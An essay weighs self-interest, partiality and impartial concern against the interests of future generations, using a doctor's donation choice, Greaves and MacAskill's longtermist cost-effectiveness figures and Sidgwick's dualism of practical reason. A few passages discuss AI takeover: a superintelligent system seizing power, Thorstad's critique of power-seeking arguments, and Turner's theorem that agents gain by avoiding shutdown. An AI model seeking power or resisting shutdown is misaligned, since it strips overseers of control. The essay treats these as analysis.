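# Self-interest, partiality and impartial concern for the long-run future

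## Self-interest, partiality and impartial concern defined

Most people care more about themselves and a few people close to them than about anyone else. Many of them also accept that nobody's interests matter more, morally, than anybody else's. Moral philosophers have long asked whether one person can coherently hold both attitudes. The long-run future makes the question harder, because the people who may live later could vastly outnumber those alive today, who will never meet most of them. The question also comes up in disputes about how much to spend on making artificial intelligence (AI) safe and how soon to build its most powerful forms.

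A hypothetical 35-year-old doctor has a daughter and an income of 60,000 dollars a year after tax. She has 6,000 dollars left after living expenses and is choosing between three uses for it: her daughter's education, a charity that protects children in poor countries from malaria, and AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing disasters. In this example, the charity would do far more good for people now alive than the education would. The research might slightly lower the chance of a disaster that would kill her, her daughter and the children the charity protects, and prevent any later generations from existing.

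### Self-interest, partiality, impartial concern

Self-interest is concern for how one's own life goes. It is also called prudence when it covers the whole of that life, so that a person at 35 takes account of their interests at 80. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes accounts based on satisfying one's desires, accounts based on having things such as knowledge or virtue that are good whether or not one wants them, and hybrids of the two. The desire account has to be limited to self-regarding desires, such as the desire for one's own pleasure, though philosophers dispute which desires are self-regarding. Without that limit, every intentional act would be self-interested, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades would be just as selfish as one who pushes someone else onto it.

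Self-interest also differs from selfishness. A doctor who has her own blood pressure checked acts from self-interest, but nobody would call her selfish. Calling someone selfish means criticising them for giving other people's interests less weight than they are due, and moral theories disagree about how much weight that is.

Her care for her daughter is different again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a parent who sets money aside so that his children will prosper long after his death. He will not be there to enjoy it, and he gets little satisfaction from it now because he cannot know whether the plan will work. He wants his children to do well. Psychological egoists deny that anyone ever wants such a thing for its own sake. If they were right, there would be no independent concern for others to reconcile with self-interest. The evidence is mostly against them.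 The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied why people who feel empathy help more, and found that their subjects helped no less when they could easily escape the distressing scene or believed that nobody would know what they had done. This evidence does not rule out a weaker claim, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism: people rarely act unselfishly, and when they do, it is typically because the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or because friends, family or favourite causes benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism treats that claim as empirically plausible.

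Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, defines partiality as the special concern people show, in their actions and attitudes, for themselves and for others with whom they have a special personal relationship. Self-interest is therefore one form of partiality, and the doctor's devotion to her daughter is another.

Partiality differs from bias, although people often use the words interchangeably. Calling an influence on a decision a bias implies that it should have had no influence, whereas calling it partiality leaves that question open. When the doctor pays for her own child's schooling, she is partial, but she may not be doing anything wrong. If she moved her child's friend up a waiting list for surgery, she would be biased, because her role forbids her to consider friendship in that decision. Some attachments that people once thought innocent, such as attachment to their own race,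 now look like plain bias, so describing an attachment as partiality does not settle whether it is also a bias.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) starts from a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert. Someone is impartial in a certain respect, with regard to a certain group, if and only if her actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group they benefit or harm. Asking whether the doctor is impartial therefore makes sense only if we specify the respect and the group. She may be impartial between her patients in the order in which she sees them, but partial when she gets home. Impartiality in this sense also need not be morally admirable. A parent who has promised an heirloom to one son and then tosses a coin for it is impartial between his sons, but he breaks his promise.

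Impartial concern means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that no individual's good is more important than any other's from "the point of view ... of the Universe". Giving equal weight to interests can still mean treating people differently. A child who would otherwise die of malaria has more at stake than a child who would otherwise go to a slightly worse school, so someone who weighs their interests impartially will favour the first child. William Godwin argued in 1793 that if a fire threatened both a chambermaid and an archbishop whose writings would benefit thousands, justice would require saving the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were one's own mother.

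### Whose interests count

How much weight each person gets is one matter and who gets any weight at all is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on impartiality calls the latter the Inclusion Problem, and raises it for immigrants, animals and future people alike. For the doctor, four scopes of concern matter most, each wider than the one before:

1. her own interests;
2. the interests of people close to her, such as her daughter;
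3. the interests of everyone now alive;
4. the interests of everyone who may ever live.

Schooling for her daughter falls under the second scope and the malaria charity under the third, but any of the four could be her reason for giving to AI safety research, since a disaster that ended humanity would also kill her. An observer who knows where someone's money goes can therefore infer little about whose interests she gave it for.

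The step from everyone now alive to everyone who may ever live divides two families of moral view. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to build AI that far surpasses human abilities, contrasts a person-affecting perspective, which focuses on the interests of existing people, with an impersonal perspective, which also takes in the generations that may or may not come to exist depending on present choices. A person-affecting view in this sense gives no weight to bringing further people into existence. (Some philosophers use the term more broadly, and also count people who will exist whatever anyone does now.)

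A person-affecting view can be impartial. It is easily mistaken for a self-interested one because it leaves out generations that may never exist and counts the person who holds it, but that person is only one of the roughly eight billion it counts. A doctor who held the view and weighed all those people equally would give her own survival no more weight than a stranger's, and her daughter's schooling no more than the same schooling for any other child. On the suppositions above, she would choose the malaria charity over the school. Her daughter would have as much reason to complain as if her mother had given everything to help people in the distant future.

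It is also a mistake to assume that a policy that is best for existing people taken together is best for the doctor, who is young and healthy. A gamble on a medical breakthrough has more to offer an 80-year-old who is already ill than the doctor. Several later disputes about AI depend on confusing what benefits people now alive with what benefits oneself or one's friends.

The confusion is understandable. *The Special Obligations Objection*, an article in an online introduction to utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall), lists both the preference for present people over future generations and the preference for fellow citizens over foreigners as intuitions in favour of partiality. Gert's definition partly supports this, since the doctor with a person-affecting view is impartial with regard to existing people but not with regard to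 all possible people. However, her reason for not extending her concern to all possible people need not be a tie to anyone. She can argue that a person who never comes into existence cannot lose anything. Many philosophers reject that argument, but it is about who can have a claim on her and does not depend on any fondness for her contemporaries.

### Agent-relative reasons, longtermism and existential risk

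Godwin asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my". Agent-relative reasons are the ones in which that pronoun does some work. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it; an agent-neutral reason does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains the test that Thomas Nagel proposed, using the example of phoning a friend to cheer her up. Write the reason as a general principle about any person p and any act A:

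- If A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.
- If A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.

In the former, the reason is agent-neutral because p does not appear in the "if" clause, and p would have just as much reason to phone a stranger whom the call would please equally. In the latter, p does appear there, so the reason is agent-relative, though it is still general because it applies to everyone who has friends. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, observed that agent-neutral theories give everyone common aims while agent-relative theories give different aims to different people. "It would educate my daughter" gives the doctor a reason that her colleagues may lack. "It would save a child from malaria" and "it would save someone now alive" are reasons for anyone who can help, and the second also shows that a person-affecting view need not be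 partial.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Defenders of strong longtermism go further, holding that long-run effects mainly determine which acts are best, or what people ought to do, chiefly because there could be so many future people. Longtermists usually rely on an impersonal view, but someone could count every possible life without being a longtermist, because they doubt that anything done today will predictably improve the distant future.

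Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom notes that it becomes a central concern from the impersonal perspective, while the salient risks from the person-affecting perspective are those of individual death. Extinction would be terrible from both perspectives, but they differ over cases that involve only individual deaths or only the loss of humanity's prospects. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, by Bostrom's figure, and none of those deaths threatens humanity's survival. A slow decline that began after everyone now alive had died could destroy humanity's prospects without shortening any of their lives.

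### Four meanings of reconciliation

Reconciling the doctor's concerns can mean at least four things: agreement, justification, permission or division. She could succeed in one sense and fail in another.

The concerns agree when they give a person reason to do the same act, as they often do in daily life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism describes a driver who takes extra care near playing children, both because she cares about them and because she does not want to be punished for reckless driving. A gift to AI safety research might be similar. If advanced AI has some chance of killing everyone within the doctor's lifetime, she has a reason to want the research for her own sake, her daughter's and everyone else's. But such agreement depends on the facts, and concerns that support the same cause can still justify different amounts. Concern for her own survival might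 justify giving a few dollars where concern for all future generations would justify giving the whole 6,000.

These concerns conflict when they favor different acts even after all the facts are known. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* offers an example. The essay considers when to deploy artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Its author was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even riskier gambles. If that is right, the doctor could have a self-interested reason to support a launch that ought to wait from an impartial point of view.

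One concern justifies another when it supplies the grounds for it. The usual attempt starts from impartial concern. Children need someone in particular to look after them, and the philosopher Robert Goodin suggested that special obligations are general duties that a society divides among its members. On this model, everyone has an interest in all children being cared for, and the doctor may pay for her daughter's schooling because she is the person assigned to care for her. The model also limits what she may do, because if other children have nobody to provide for them, their claims on her are as strong as if the duties had never been divided.

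*The Special Obligations Objection* illustrates this limit clearly with a parent who can save either her own child or five others. For a utilitarian, the right act is to save the five, but the right attitude is the love that would lead her to save the one. If she acts on that love, she does what Parfit calls blameless wrongdoing. The attempted justification fails here because it covers her motive but not her act. It also fails if it misstates parents' reasons. Most parents would say that it does, and that the doctor pays the fees because the girl is her daughter, not because a sensible division of labour has assigned her this child. Other philosophers argue in the opposite direction, from personal attachments to concern for the future. Their argument would fail if those attachments did not extend to the people who matter on the impartial view.

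Permission means that morality allows the doctor to act on either concern, so she may pay for the school or give to the charity. Lange uses "options" for permissions to do less than the impartially best thing because doing so serves one's own interests or those of people close to one. Another common name is "prerogatives". His example is taking one unit of happiness for oneself when one could have given five to a stranger. Philosophers disagree about what justifies such permissions, whether personal projects, relationships or the worth of the particular people one loves.

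The doctor may not be free to choose between the school fees and charity. If there are no options, as Shelly Kagan argued in 1989, the fees are wrong whenever the money would do more good elsewhere. If she has an associative duty to her daughter, meaning a duty that comes with the relationship, some gifts to charity would wrong the girl. Lange thinks most people accept both options and associative duties. The boundary between them still has to be settled, and education is a hard case because a better education for one child can mean an unfair advantage over others. In *Parental partiality and justice*, Seglow (2017) describes two ways to ease that conflict. One grants parents rights only to a particular kind of valuable relationship with their children. The other builds moral limits, perhaps including egalitarian justice, into the idea of parental partiality. Either way, an evening spent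 reading with her daughter is probably easier to defend than fees for a selective school. Even where the doctor is permitted to choose, the permission gives her no guidance about which concern to follow.

Division means that each concern gets a share of her money or time. The doctor might put 3,000 dollars towards the school, 2,000 towards malaria and 1,000 towards AI safety. People do live like this, and its appeal is that every concern gets something. But she needs a reason for choosing those shares over others. Without one, she will keep to them only until one concern feels more pressing. Impartial concern in particular is hard to reconcile with dividing the money. A donor who cares only about doing the most good sends each dollar wherever it will help most. Since 1,000 dollars is usually too little to change where that is, the next 1,000 should go to the same place, and so on until the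 school money has gone there too. Some goods are also hard to divide. Half the fees for a school place may buy no place at all, in which case the daughter misses out on her education and the charity still gets less than it could have.

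## The argument that the long-run future outweighs everything else

Some philosophers think the doctor's choice is not even close. So many people may live after everyone now alive has died, they argue, that a tiny improvement in those people's prospects matters more than anything 6,000 dollars could do for her daughter or for children at risk of malaria. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, breaks the reasoning into four premises before attacking the claim that distant people matter equally:

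1. The long-run future may contain an enormous number of people.
2. Those people should matter to us as much as our contemporaries do.
3. We can affect whether they exist and how well they live, at least by shifting the probabilities.
4. If an act would affect that many people in expectation, we ought to do it, and this reason overrides almost any other.

The conclusion is strong longtermism, and reaching it does not require utilitarianism. As Riedener points out, the reasoning works on any view that gives more than trivial weight to increasing expected total welfare (the welfare in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, then added up).

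### The size of the future

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) write that humanity still has over 200,000 years to go if it lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth should remain habitable for humans for about a billion years. They take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, which differ in how far civilisation spreads and whether conscious digital minds are possible.

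| Where civilisation lives | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

Nobody knows which of these estimates is closest to the truth, but the argument depends only on the expected number of future people, which large possibilities raise far more than small ones lower it. A 50 per cent chance of no future people halves the expected number, while a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 people to it.

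Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also use two smaller ones, because they do not want the case to depend entirely on slim chances of speculative futures. Their low estimate, 10^18, assumes a one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of digital minds or of spreading further. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, rules out space settlement and digital minds.

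The claim that future people matter equally extends impartial concern across time. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson treats date of birth like race, sex or nationality. On this view, someone's well-being has the same moral value whether they are born in 1960 or 2960, and helping them is equally important if it is equally easy and predictable. Even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat the argument, as Greaves and MacAskill admit, but very few moral philosophers accept one.

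### Affecting people so far away

Greaves and MacAskill accept that many decisions have no foreseeable effect on anyone a thousand years from now, but they look for exceptions in persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI system could be another, whether the system seized power for itself or a dictator installed it to enforce his ideology after his death. If an act today raises the chance that the world enters a better persistent state rather than a worse one, its expected effect does not fade with time.

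Greaves and MacAskill compare efforts to improve the long-run future with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about 4,000 dollars, or 0.025 lives per 100 dollars. They count only the nets' near-term effects. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and they estimate that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The billion therefore lowers the risk by at least 1 in 100,000, and each 100 dollars lowers it by at least 1 in a trillion. If 10^24 people are still to come, 100 dollars does at least as much good, in expectation, as saving a trillion lives.

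| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per 100 dollars | 10^24 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the two larger estimates, all the long-term interventions are more cost-effective than bednets. On the smallest, only AI safety work is, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They rely on surveys in which experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, and then choose a much lower figure to be cautious.

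### From what is best to what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill call this thesis about which acts are best axiological strong longtermism. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take the far future to begin roughly a century from now, and they judge options by their prospects on the evidence available at the time, not by how things turn out. The thesis does not cover every decision. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney observe that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, well short of one that would govern nearly everything we do.

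Deontic strong longtermism holds that, in those same decisions, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. The doctor could accept the axiological thesis and reject this one. She could agree that AI safety research would do the most good but deny that she has to do the most good, especially with money that would help her daughter. Most people who aren't utilitarians can take that position, but utilitarians cannot, because they hold that the best act is the required one.

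Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. It uses the idea of a side-constraint, a moral ban on certain ways of bringing about good results, such as torturing someone. In outline:

- If a great deal of good is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way and acting would override only fairly minor prerogatives, then one ought to pick an option that is at least close to the best.
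- The most important decisions people face today are like that.
- So in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option.

The opening premise is meant to be one that non-utilitarians already accept. It is compatible with an absolute ban on torture, and with a permission to save one's own child however many other lives are at stake. It excludes only moral views on which even minor permissions hold however high the stakes. In wartime, people may plausibly lose their usual permission to buy luxuries, to live with their families and even to stay out of serious danger, and a natural explanation is that much more is at stake than usual.

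The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects even this much. In her view, the duty to help others requires us to help often enough but lets us choose whom we help and how, so it never becomes a duty to make things go best. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds with a case in which your finger is already resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. It would hardly be decent to refuse to press it on the grounds that your chosen cause is music. If a second button would support the arts and only one of the two can work, some people may think it permissible to choose the arts, but they would change their minds if the lifeguard button also prevented a genocide.

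The essay adds that doing more good would be morally better even if nobody had a duty to do it, and that good people want to do more than the minimum. That is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion, because a doctor who paid the school fees would have passed up something better without doing anything wrong.

Pressing the button also requires no sacrifice, so it is a good model of the doctor's position once she has decided how much to give away and only has to choose between malaria and AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill say that their case is clearest for that kind of choice and for the choice of a career. The button is a poor model of her decision whether to give the 6,000 dollars away at all. School fees matter more than a luxury and less than her daughter's life, and the stakes-sensitivity argument does not determine where between the two a prerogative stops being minor. Greaves and MacAskill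 leave that to the existing debate about how much morality can demand, adding only that few people in rich countries are anywhere near a plausible limit. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, thinks that this debate looks very different once the far future is considered.

Other critics object to adding up small benefits across many people. The doctor's gift gives any particular future person only a minute chance of a benefit, and on non-aggregative views, benefits this small cannot add up to a duty, however many people receive them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also expect to make only a tiny difference to any one other person, and that people are clearly obliged to act in at least some cases of this kind. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

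### How much her daughter would have to count

Suppose an act has a one in a billion chance of saving the lives of 10^24 future people. In expectation it saves 10^24 ÷ 10^9 = 10^15 lives, or a quadrillion. Suppose the doctor could save her daughter's life instead, and she gives her daughter a million times the weight of a stranger. The act that might save future people still has 10^15 ÷ 10^6 = 10^9 times the expected value of saving her daughter. She would have to give her daughter more than a quadrillion times a stranger's weight for saving her daughter to have the higher expected value.

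More generally, if p is the chance that the act makes the difference, N is the number of future people it would then affect, and w is the weight she gives her daughter, the future people outweigh her daughter when pN is greater than w. Her ethical outlook determines w, but p and N are empirical estimates. If pN is only 1,000 and w is a million, her daughter outweighs the future people by a factor of 1,000. pN could be that low because the act has a one in a billion chance of affecting only a trillion people, or because it has a one in 10^21 chance of affecting 10^24.

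On the AI figures above, 6,000 dollars would save an expected 6 × 10^13 lives on the main estimate, 60 million on the low one and 6,000 on the restricted one. With a weight of a million, the doctor should put the future first on the main and low estimates and save her daughter on the restricted one. She loves her daughter equally in all three cases, so two equally devoted parents could disagree about what to do because one of them expects humanity to settle other planets.

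A million is an extreme weight, since it would mean letting 999,999 strangers die to save one's own child. With a weight of 1,000, which is still very partial, all three estimates outweigh the daughter's life. School fees are harder to defend than a life-saving operation. If better schooling is worth a hundredth of a life, even a weight of a million makes it count for only 10,000 strangers' lives, which is narrowly more than 6,000 but far less than the larger figures. Riedener finds similarly that distant people still dominate when he discounts them by a factor of 100,000. This is one reason he looks for an objection that does not depend on a fixed multiplier.

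### Objections to the estimates

Several objections concern pN itself. On the same AI figures, the doctor's 6,000 dollars would have about a one in 17 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, whereas the same sum spent on bednets would save one or two lives on average. It can seem fanatical to prefer the tiny chance. Greaves and MacAskill give a purer example, in which one can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

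Their reply draws on a proof by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The proof uses a series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit and ends with the long shot. Each gamble is very slightly less likely to pay out than the one before but offers a much larger prize. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit to the long shot, and whose preferences are consistent along the series, must at some point hold that no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability, which is also hard to believe. They add that the odds are less extreme for a whole society. A billion dollars buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting disaster, and nobody calls cyclists fanatical for wearing helmets against a one in a million risk of death. They acknowledge that this helps governments more than it helps the doctor. It also leaves open the odd possibility that a society ought to fund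 work that each of its members could reasonably decline to support.

A different worry is that we know too little about the future. In *What we don't owe the future*, Chugg asks us to imagine someone in the year 1000 trying to influence the present, when they could not have recognised our problems or understood our desires. This is a good objection to attempts to design the future in detail, but a weaker one to attempts to ensure that there is a future at all. If people in the year 1000 had been able to stop a plague that would have killed everyone, we would have benefited even if they badly misunderstood us.

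It is harder to know whether the work helps at all. AI safety research, for instance, might make dangerous systems easier to sell and so speed their arrival. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to assume that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, and they calculate which assumptions would make bednets the better use of money. If there are 10^14 people to come, the risk of catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and a billion dollars removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk, then 100 dollars would save 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call that combination of assumptions unreasonable, but they accept that this is contentious and list their cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case.

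Some views in population ethics remove most of N. On a person-affecting view, it is no loss if 10^24 possible people never exist, so preventing extinction has much less value. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some AI disasters would leave an enormous population living badly, and that preventing those would improve lives without adding any. But the better future would mostly contain different people from the worse one, so it is unclear that anyone would be better off. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, examines what this puzzle, the non-identity problem, means for deontic longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would leave governments with no duty to protect future people's welfare from climate change, which they think is clearly wrong.

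Their reply does not help against a view that counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive. On that view, their cautious AI figures imply that spending 100 dollars on AI safety saves at most 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets achieve. If the risk is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, AI safety saves more lives than bednets even on this view.

The most recent objection, in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is to the argument that AI systems will try to take power from humanity because power is useful for almost any goal. He points out that money would be useful for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that AI is an existential threat in this way, one has to show that a wide range of systems would want power badly enough to permanently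 disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad argues that neither informal arguments about badly specified goals nor a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues establishes this. The theorem shows, roughly, that under most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open than by letting itself be shut down. Thorstad replies that most ways of shuffling his own values would have him robbing old ladies, but this is very little evidence about how likely he was to become a robber. He also reports that the language model GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. That is weaker evidence, since a system that gives the right answer in conversation might still act differently when carrying out a task.

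Even if Thorstad is right that these arguments fail, it does not follow that the risk is negligible, and Greaves and MacAskill assumed a risk of only 0.1 per cent. Their worry about dictators does not require AI systems to seek power for themselves, and their asteroid and pandemic examples do not involve AI. With 10^14 people to come, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many expected lives per dollar as bednets, so if the other assumptions hold, bednets would be the better choice only if the risk were below one in four million. For someone who put it that low and expected no more than 10^14 future people, the best remaining long-term option would be pandemic prevention, which saves an expected 0.02 lives per 100 dollars, slightly fewer than the 0.025 saved by bednets.

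## Whether reason can rank self-interest against the good of all

Comparing pN with w assumes that the doctor can measure her own good, or her daughter's, on the same scale as everyone else's. Sidgwick doubted that reason provides such a scale. He thought reason requires each of us to pursue both our own good and the good of all, but gives us no way to rank one above the other. He called this the dualism of practical reason. He saw it as a conflict between self-interest and the general good, so it concerns the doctor's own life and comfort before her daughter's.

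### Two axioms and a clash

Sidgwick was looking for principles as evident as the axioms of arithmetic, and he thought most everyday moral rules fell short of that standard. "I ought to keep my promises" might be true, but he thought it needed a justification. He found a few very abstract principles more evident, and two of them lead to the dualism.

The axiom of prudence concerns the parts of a single life. In Sidgwick's words, "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". The doctor may prefer a holiday this year to one at 80 because she might not live that long or would enjoy it more now, but not merely because it comes sooner.

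Sidgwick built the axiom of benevolence in the same way. A person's good on the whole is made up of her good at different moments, and universal good is made up of the good of different individuals. If no moment matters more just because it comes earlier, no individual matters more just because of who they are. Sidgwick added that a rational being must aim at good generally, not just at part of it. It follows that the doctor must care about a stranger's good as much as her own, unless the stranger has less at stake or she is less able to know or secure what would be good for him.

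The axiom of prudence does not by itself conflict with impartiality, because it covers only how the doctor should treat the parts of her own life. Skorupski (2001) points out in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that most of Sidgwick's statements of egoism only forbid preferring one's nearer good to one's later good, which an impartial person can also accept. The conflict comes from a further claim, that the distinction between individuals is real and fundamental. The doctor is concerned with the quality of her own existence in a way that she is not concerned with anyone else's. Sidgwick did not see how anyone could prove that this difference should not affect her ultimate aim.

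The same claim limits what one can say to an egoist. If he maintains that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he must accept that anyone else's equal happiness is just as good. But he can say only that his happiness is the ultimate end for him, and then no argument for benevolence works against him. Sidgwick did not think such a person was confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) quotes an 1889 essay in which he reported being convinced that he ought to give up his own happiness whenever others would gain more than he lost. He was also convinced that doing so would be irrational unless he was somehow, at some time, repaid, so he could consistently hold both convictions only if such sacrifices were always repaid.

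### Why only a just afterlife would do

Sidgwick thought that duty and self-interest coincide most of the time, because in ordinary life the law, other people's opinion, conscience and sympathy reward good conduct. He even thought selfishness was the most flagrant form of imprudence, since self-absorbed people tire of their pleasures quickly and miss the satisfaction of helping those they love.

However, it is not enough for duty and self-interest to coincide most of the time. Duty occasionally requires someone to die, and few people who thought about it coolly would say that person gained by it. Sympathy can also make the conflict worse, because people feel it most strongly for a handful of others. When duty requires a father to sacrifice his children's happiness as well as his own, his sympathy for them pulls him away from duty. Sidgwick also mentions people who would do the most good by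 working in comparative solitude for ends they never hope to see realised. Much work on behalf of distant generations fits this description.

A God who rewarded everyone for promoting the general happiness would reconcile self-interest with the good of all. So would an impersonal law like the one Sidgwick found in Buddhism, under which good conduct brings its own reward. The reward would not have to match what people deserved, as long as it made doing their duty worth their while. *Sidgwick, Origen, and the Reconciliation of Egoism and Morality* argues that ending the dualism demands less than a theistic religion does, especially regarding personal immortality. But someone who dies for others at 30 can be rewarded only after death.

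Sidgwick wanted to believe that people would be rewarded for promoting the good of all. In a letter of 1870 he gave the conflict between virtue and happiness as a main reason for believing in immortality, since he saw no other way out of what he called "intolerable anarchy". Yet he did not consider the belief established. When he examined his moral convictions, he found it evident that he should promote universal good, but not equally evident that he would be rewarded for it. His wish for a reward proved little, because so many human wishes go unfulfilled. He also could not follow Kant's advice to regard duties as if they were God's commands while having no grounds for thinking that God existed. He had already resigned his Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer subscribe in good conscience to the Church of England's articles of faith.

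So he looked for evidence. He helped found the Society for Psychical Research in 1882 and spent years studying mediums, apparitions and telepathy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the work never produced the proof of survival he sought, and at the end of his life he thought it had been largely a waste of time.

He did allow that if science also rests on assumptions we accept only because our beliefs would not cohere without them, a similar assumption in ethics is harder to reject. The parallel is not very close. We rely on the regularity of nature in every prediction we make, and we could see it fail, whereas nothing we observe in this life could count against the assumption that we will be repaid in the next.

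In the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick concluded that without that assumption, the "Cosmos" of duty was reduced to chaos. Later editions were less bleak in tone but much the same in substance. Even then, reason still supports duty wherever duty and interest agree. When they conflict, reason no longer moves us either way, and we act on the stronger impulse. If the doctor had to risk her life to save ten patients, she would act on her courage or her fear, whichever was stronger, and neither choice would be contrary to reason.

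### Weighing the two kinds of reason

It is hard to say exactly which claims contradict each other, and Skorupski tries several formulations. If egoism means that only the doctor's own good gives her reasons to act, and impartialism means that only the general good does, then the two contradict each other, and not even a just God or an afterlife could make both true. If instead her own good and the general good each give her some reason to act, there is no contradiction. She has a reason to keep her 6,000 dollars and a reason to give it away, much as she might have a reason to drive to work and a reason to take the train. She could give her own good some extra weight. Skorupski notes that Sidgwick must have meant something else, because this version contains no conflict that an afterlife could resolve.

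Many later philosophers have nonetheless accepted both kinds of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger Crisp treats one's own good and the general good as separate sources of reasons and does not think that this leaves practical reason in chaos. Kurt Baier argued that Sidgwick had failed to distinguish reasons that require an act from reasons that merely permit it. If the two reasons only permit incompatible acts, they do not contradict each other as two requirements would, and a person may choose either act.

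Parfit came to a similar view in *On What Matters* (2011). He held that when one act would be impartially better and another would be better for oneself or for people to whom one has close ties, one often has sufficient reason to do either. This view also takes account of the doctor's tie to her daughter. Sidgwick's two standpoints left that tie out, because an egoist could count the girl only as a source of her mother's happiness and an impartial observer could count her only as one child among many.

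Parfit thought that we can compare self-interested and impartial reasons, though only roughly, and that self-interested reasons are sometimes much weaker. A doctor would not have sufficient reason to let a stranger die to save herself from a scratch. Suppose, for illustration, that she can rationally count her own life as equal to anything between one and 1,000 strangers' lives. She could then rationally save either herself or 500 strangers, but reason would require her to save 5,000 strangers rather than herself.

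Longtermist numbers are far outside any such range, even on the low estimate of 60 million expected lives for her 6,000 dollars. If that estimate is right, the long-run future wins against any limit that has a plausible size. If there is no limit, reason could never fault someone who let everybody else die to save herself. Parfit's view therefore removes the contradiction but gives self-interest little protection against very large numbers. (Whether morality permits her to put herself first is a separate matter, since an act can be rational and still be wrong.)

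Skorupski's solution is to deny that the two principles have the same standing. In his view, only the impartial principle comes from pure practical reason. Prudence gets its force from desire, just as ordinary moral rules get theirs from the sentiment of blame. Pure reason is then undivided, and practical reason in a broader sense has many principles instead of two. But as Skorupski says, where a principle comes from and what can override it are different questions. An egoist could accept his account of prudence's origins and still ask why a reason rooted in desire should give way.

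### Whether evolution explains egoism away

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), try to resolve the dualism by discrediting egoism. They argue that creatures that gave their own survival special importance left more descendants than others. We would therefore find egoism compelling whether or not it was true, so finding it compelling is no evidence for it. Equal concern for complete strangers is harder to explain this way, because it would have been a handicap. They suggest that we recognise its truth through a general capacity to reason. That capacity evolved because it solved practical problems, but it evolved as a whole, so it also lets us understand advanced physics and mathematics that never helped anyone to survive.

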